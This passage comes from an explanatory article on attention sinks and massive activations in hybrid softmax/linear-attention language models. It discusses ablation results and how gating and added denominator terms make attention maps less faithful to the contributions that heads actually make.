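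In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, layer 11 wrote an extreme value into a single dimension of the token, the token acted as a sink in the softmax attention of layer 12, and layer 12 then largely cancelled the value. In models of this size with one softmax layer in three, the values between peaks stayed high, at 78 to 93 percent of the neighboring peaks. With one softmax layer in twelve, they dropped to 7 to 27 percent. Ordinary transformers may thus show a long plateau because every layer uses softmax attention, so cancelling the value between layers would serve no purpose.

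The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5. In Su and colleagues' own training runs, gates on the softmax layers made the peaks much smaller but did not eliminate them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no massive activations in the related Qwen3-Next. The two findings are compatible because a peak can stand out from neighboring layers without reaching the threshold for a massive activation.

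The peaks also affect the output. In six hybrids, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero before each softmax layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. It fell most on tasks that require finding something in the text, dropping from 36.9 to 4.3 percent on the hardest needle-in-a-haystack test but only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent on questions about everyday physics. In further controls, deleting four random values had little effect.

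Su and colleagues still saw substantial losses when they kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original value, so the damage doesn't come only from RMSNorm enlarging the token's other values. The softmax layers in these hybrids therefore depend on the extreme values themselves, as well as their effect on the other dimensions.

### Attention maps without a sink

In their survey of attention sinks, Su and colleagues say that sinks complicate interpretability. A model without sinks might therefore have more faithful attention maps, but there seems to be no published test of this. Studies of modified architectures measure perplexity, accuracy, activation sizes and the attention that sinks receive, but they don't compare the remaining attention weights with the effects of removing tokens.

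These designs also change attention maps. With an added term in the denominator, a row sums to less than 1, and the larger the shortfall, the less the head takes from the text. In the example with three scores of −3, the row is 0.04, 0.04, 0.04. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 would hide the shortfall, just as rescaling after deleting a sink's column hides the weight the sink received.

A gate has the opposite effect. The weights still sum to 1, but the map doesn't include the number that multiplies the result. Take two heads whose projected value vectors for "cat" are equally long:

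| | Weight on "cat" | Gate | Weight × gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

Head A has by far the darker cell on the map but contributes less. Such cases may be common, since the gates in Qiu and colleagues' best model averaged only 0.116. In an ordinary model, a dark stripe on the first token is a sign that a head may be doing little. A gated model lacks this sign, and an idle head can have a sharp pattern that looks meaningful.

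Norm-weighted attention and contribution weights can correct for this if they include the gate. Multiplying each weighted vector by the gate is enough when each head has a single gate. If each dimension has its own gate, the gates have to be applied to the value vector before the output matrix W_O, so a token's projected value vector differs between the positions that attend to it.

Attention maps of hybrid models show only part of how information moves between positions. In Qwen3.5, a quarter of the layers have softmax weights, and the linear-attention layers between them also move information. Attention rollout over the softmax layers alone would miss what the linear-attention layers contribute.

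A direct test of faithfulness could use pairs of models that differ only in the gate, such as those Qiu and colleagues trained. Researchers would rank the tokens in each model by attention, with and without the gate's factor, and compare the rankings with the effects of removing tokens. They would have to keep the first token in both models, because the model without the gate depends on it as a sink.
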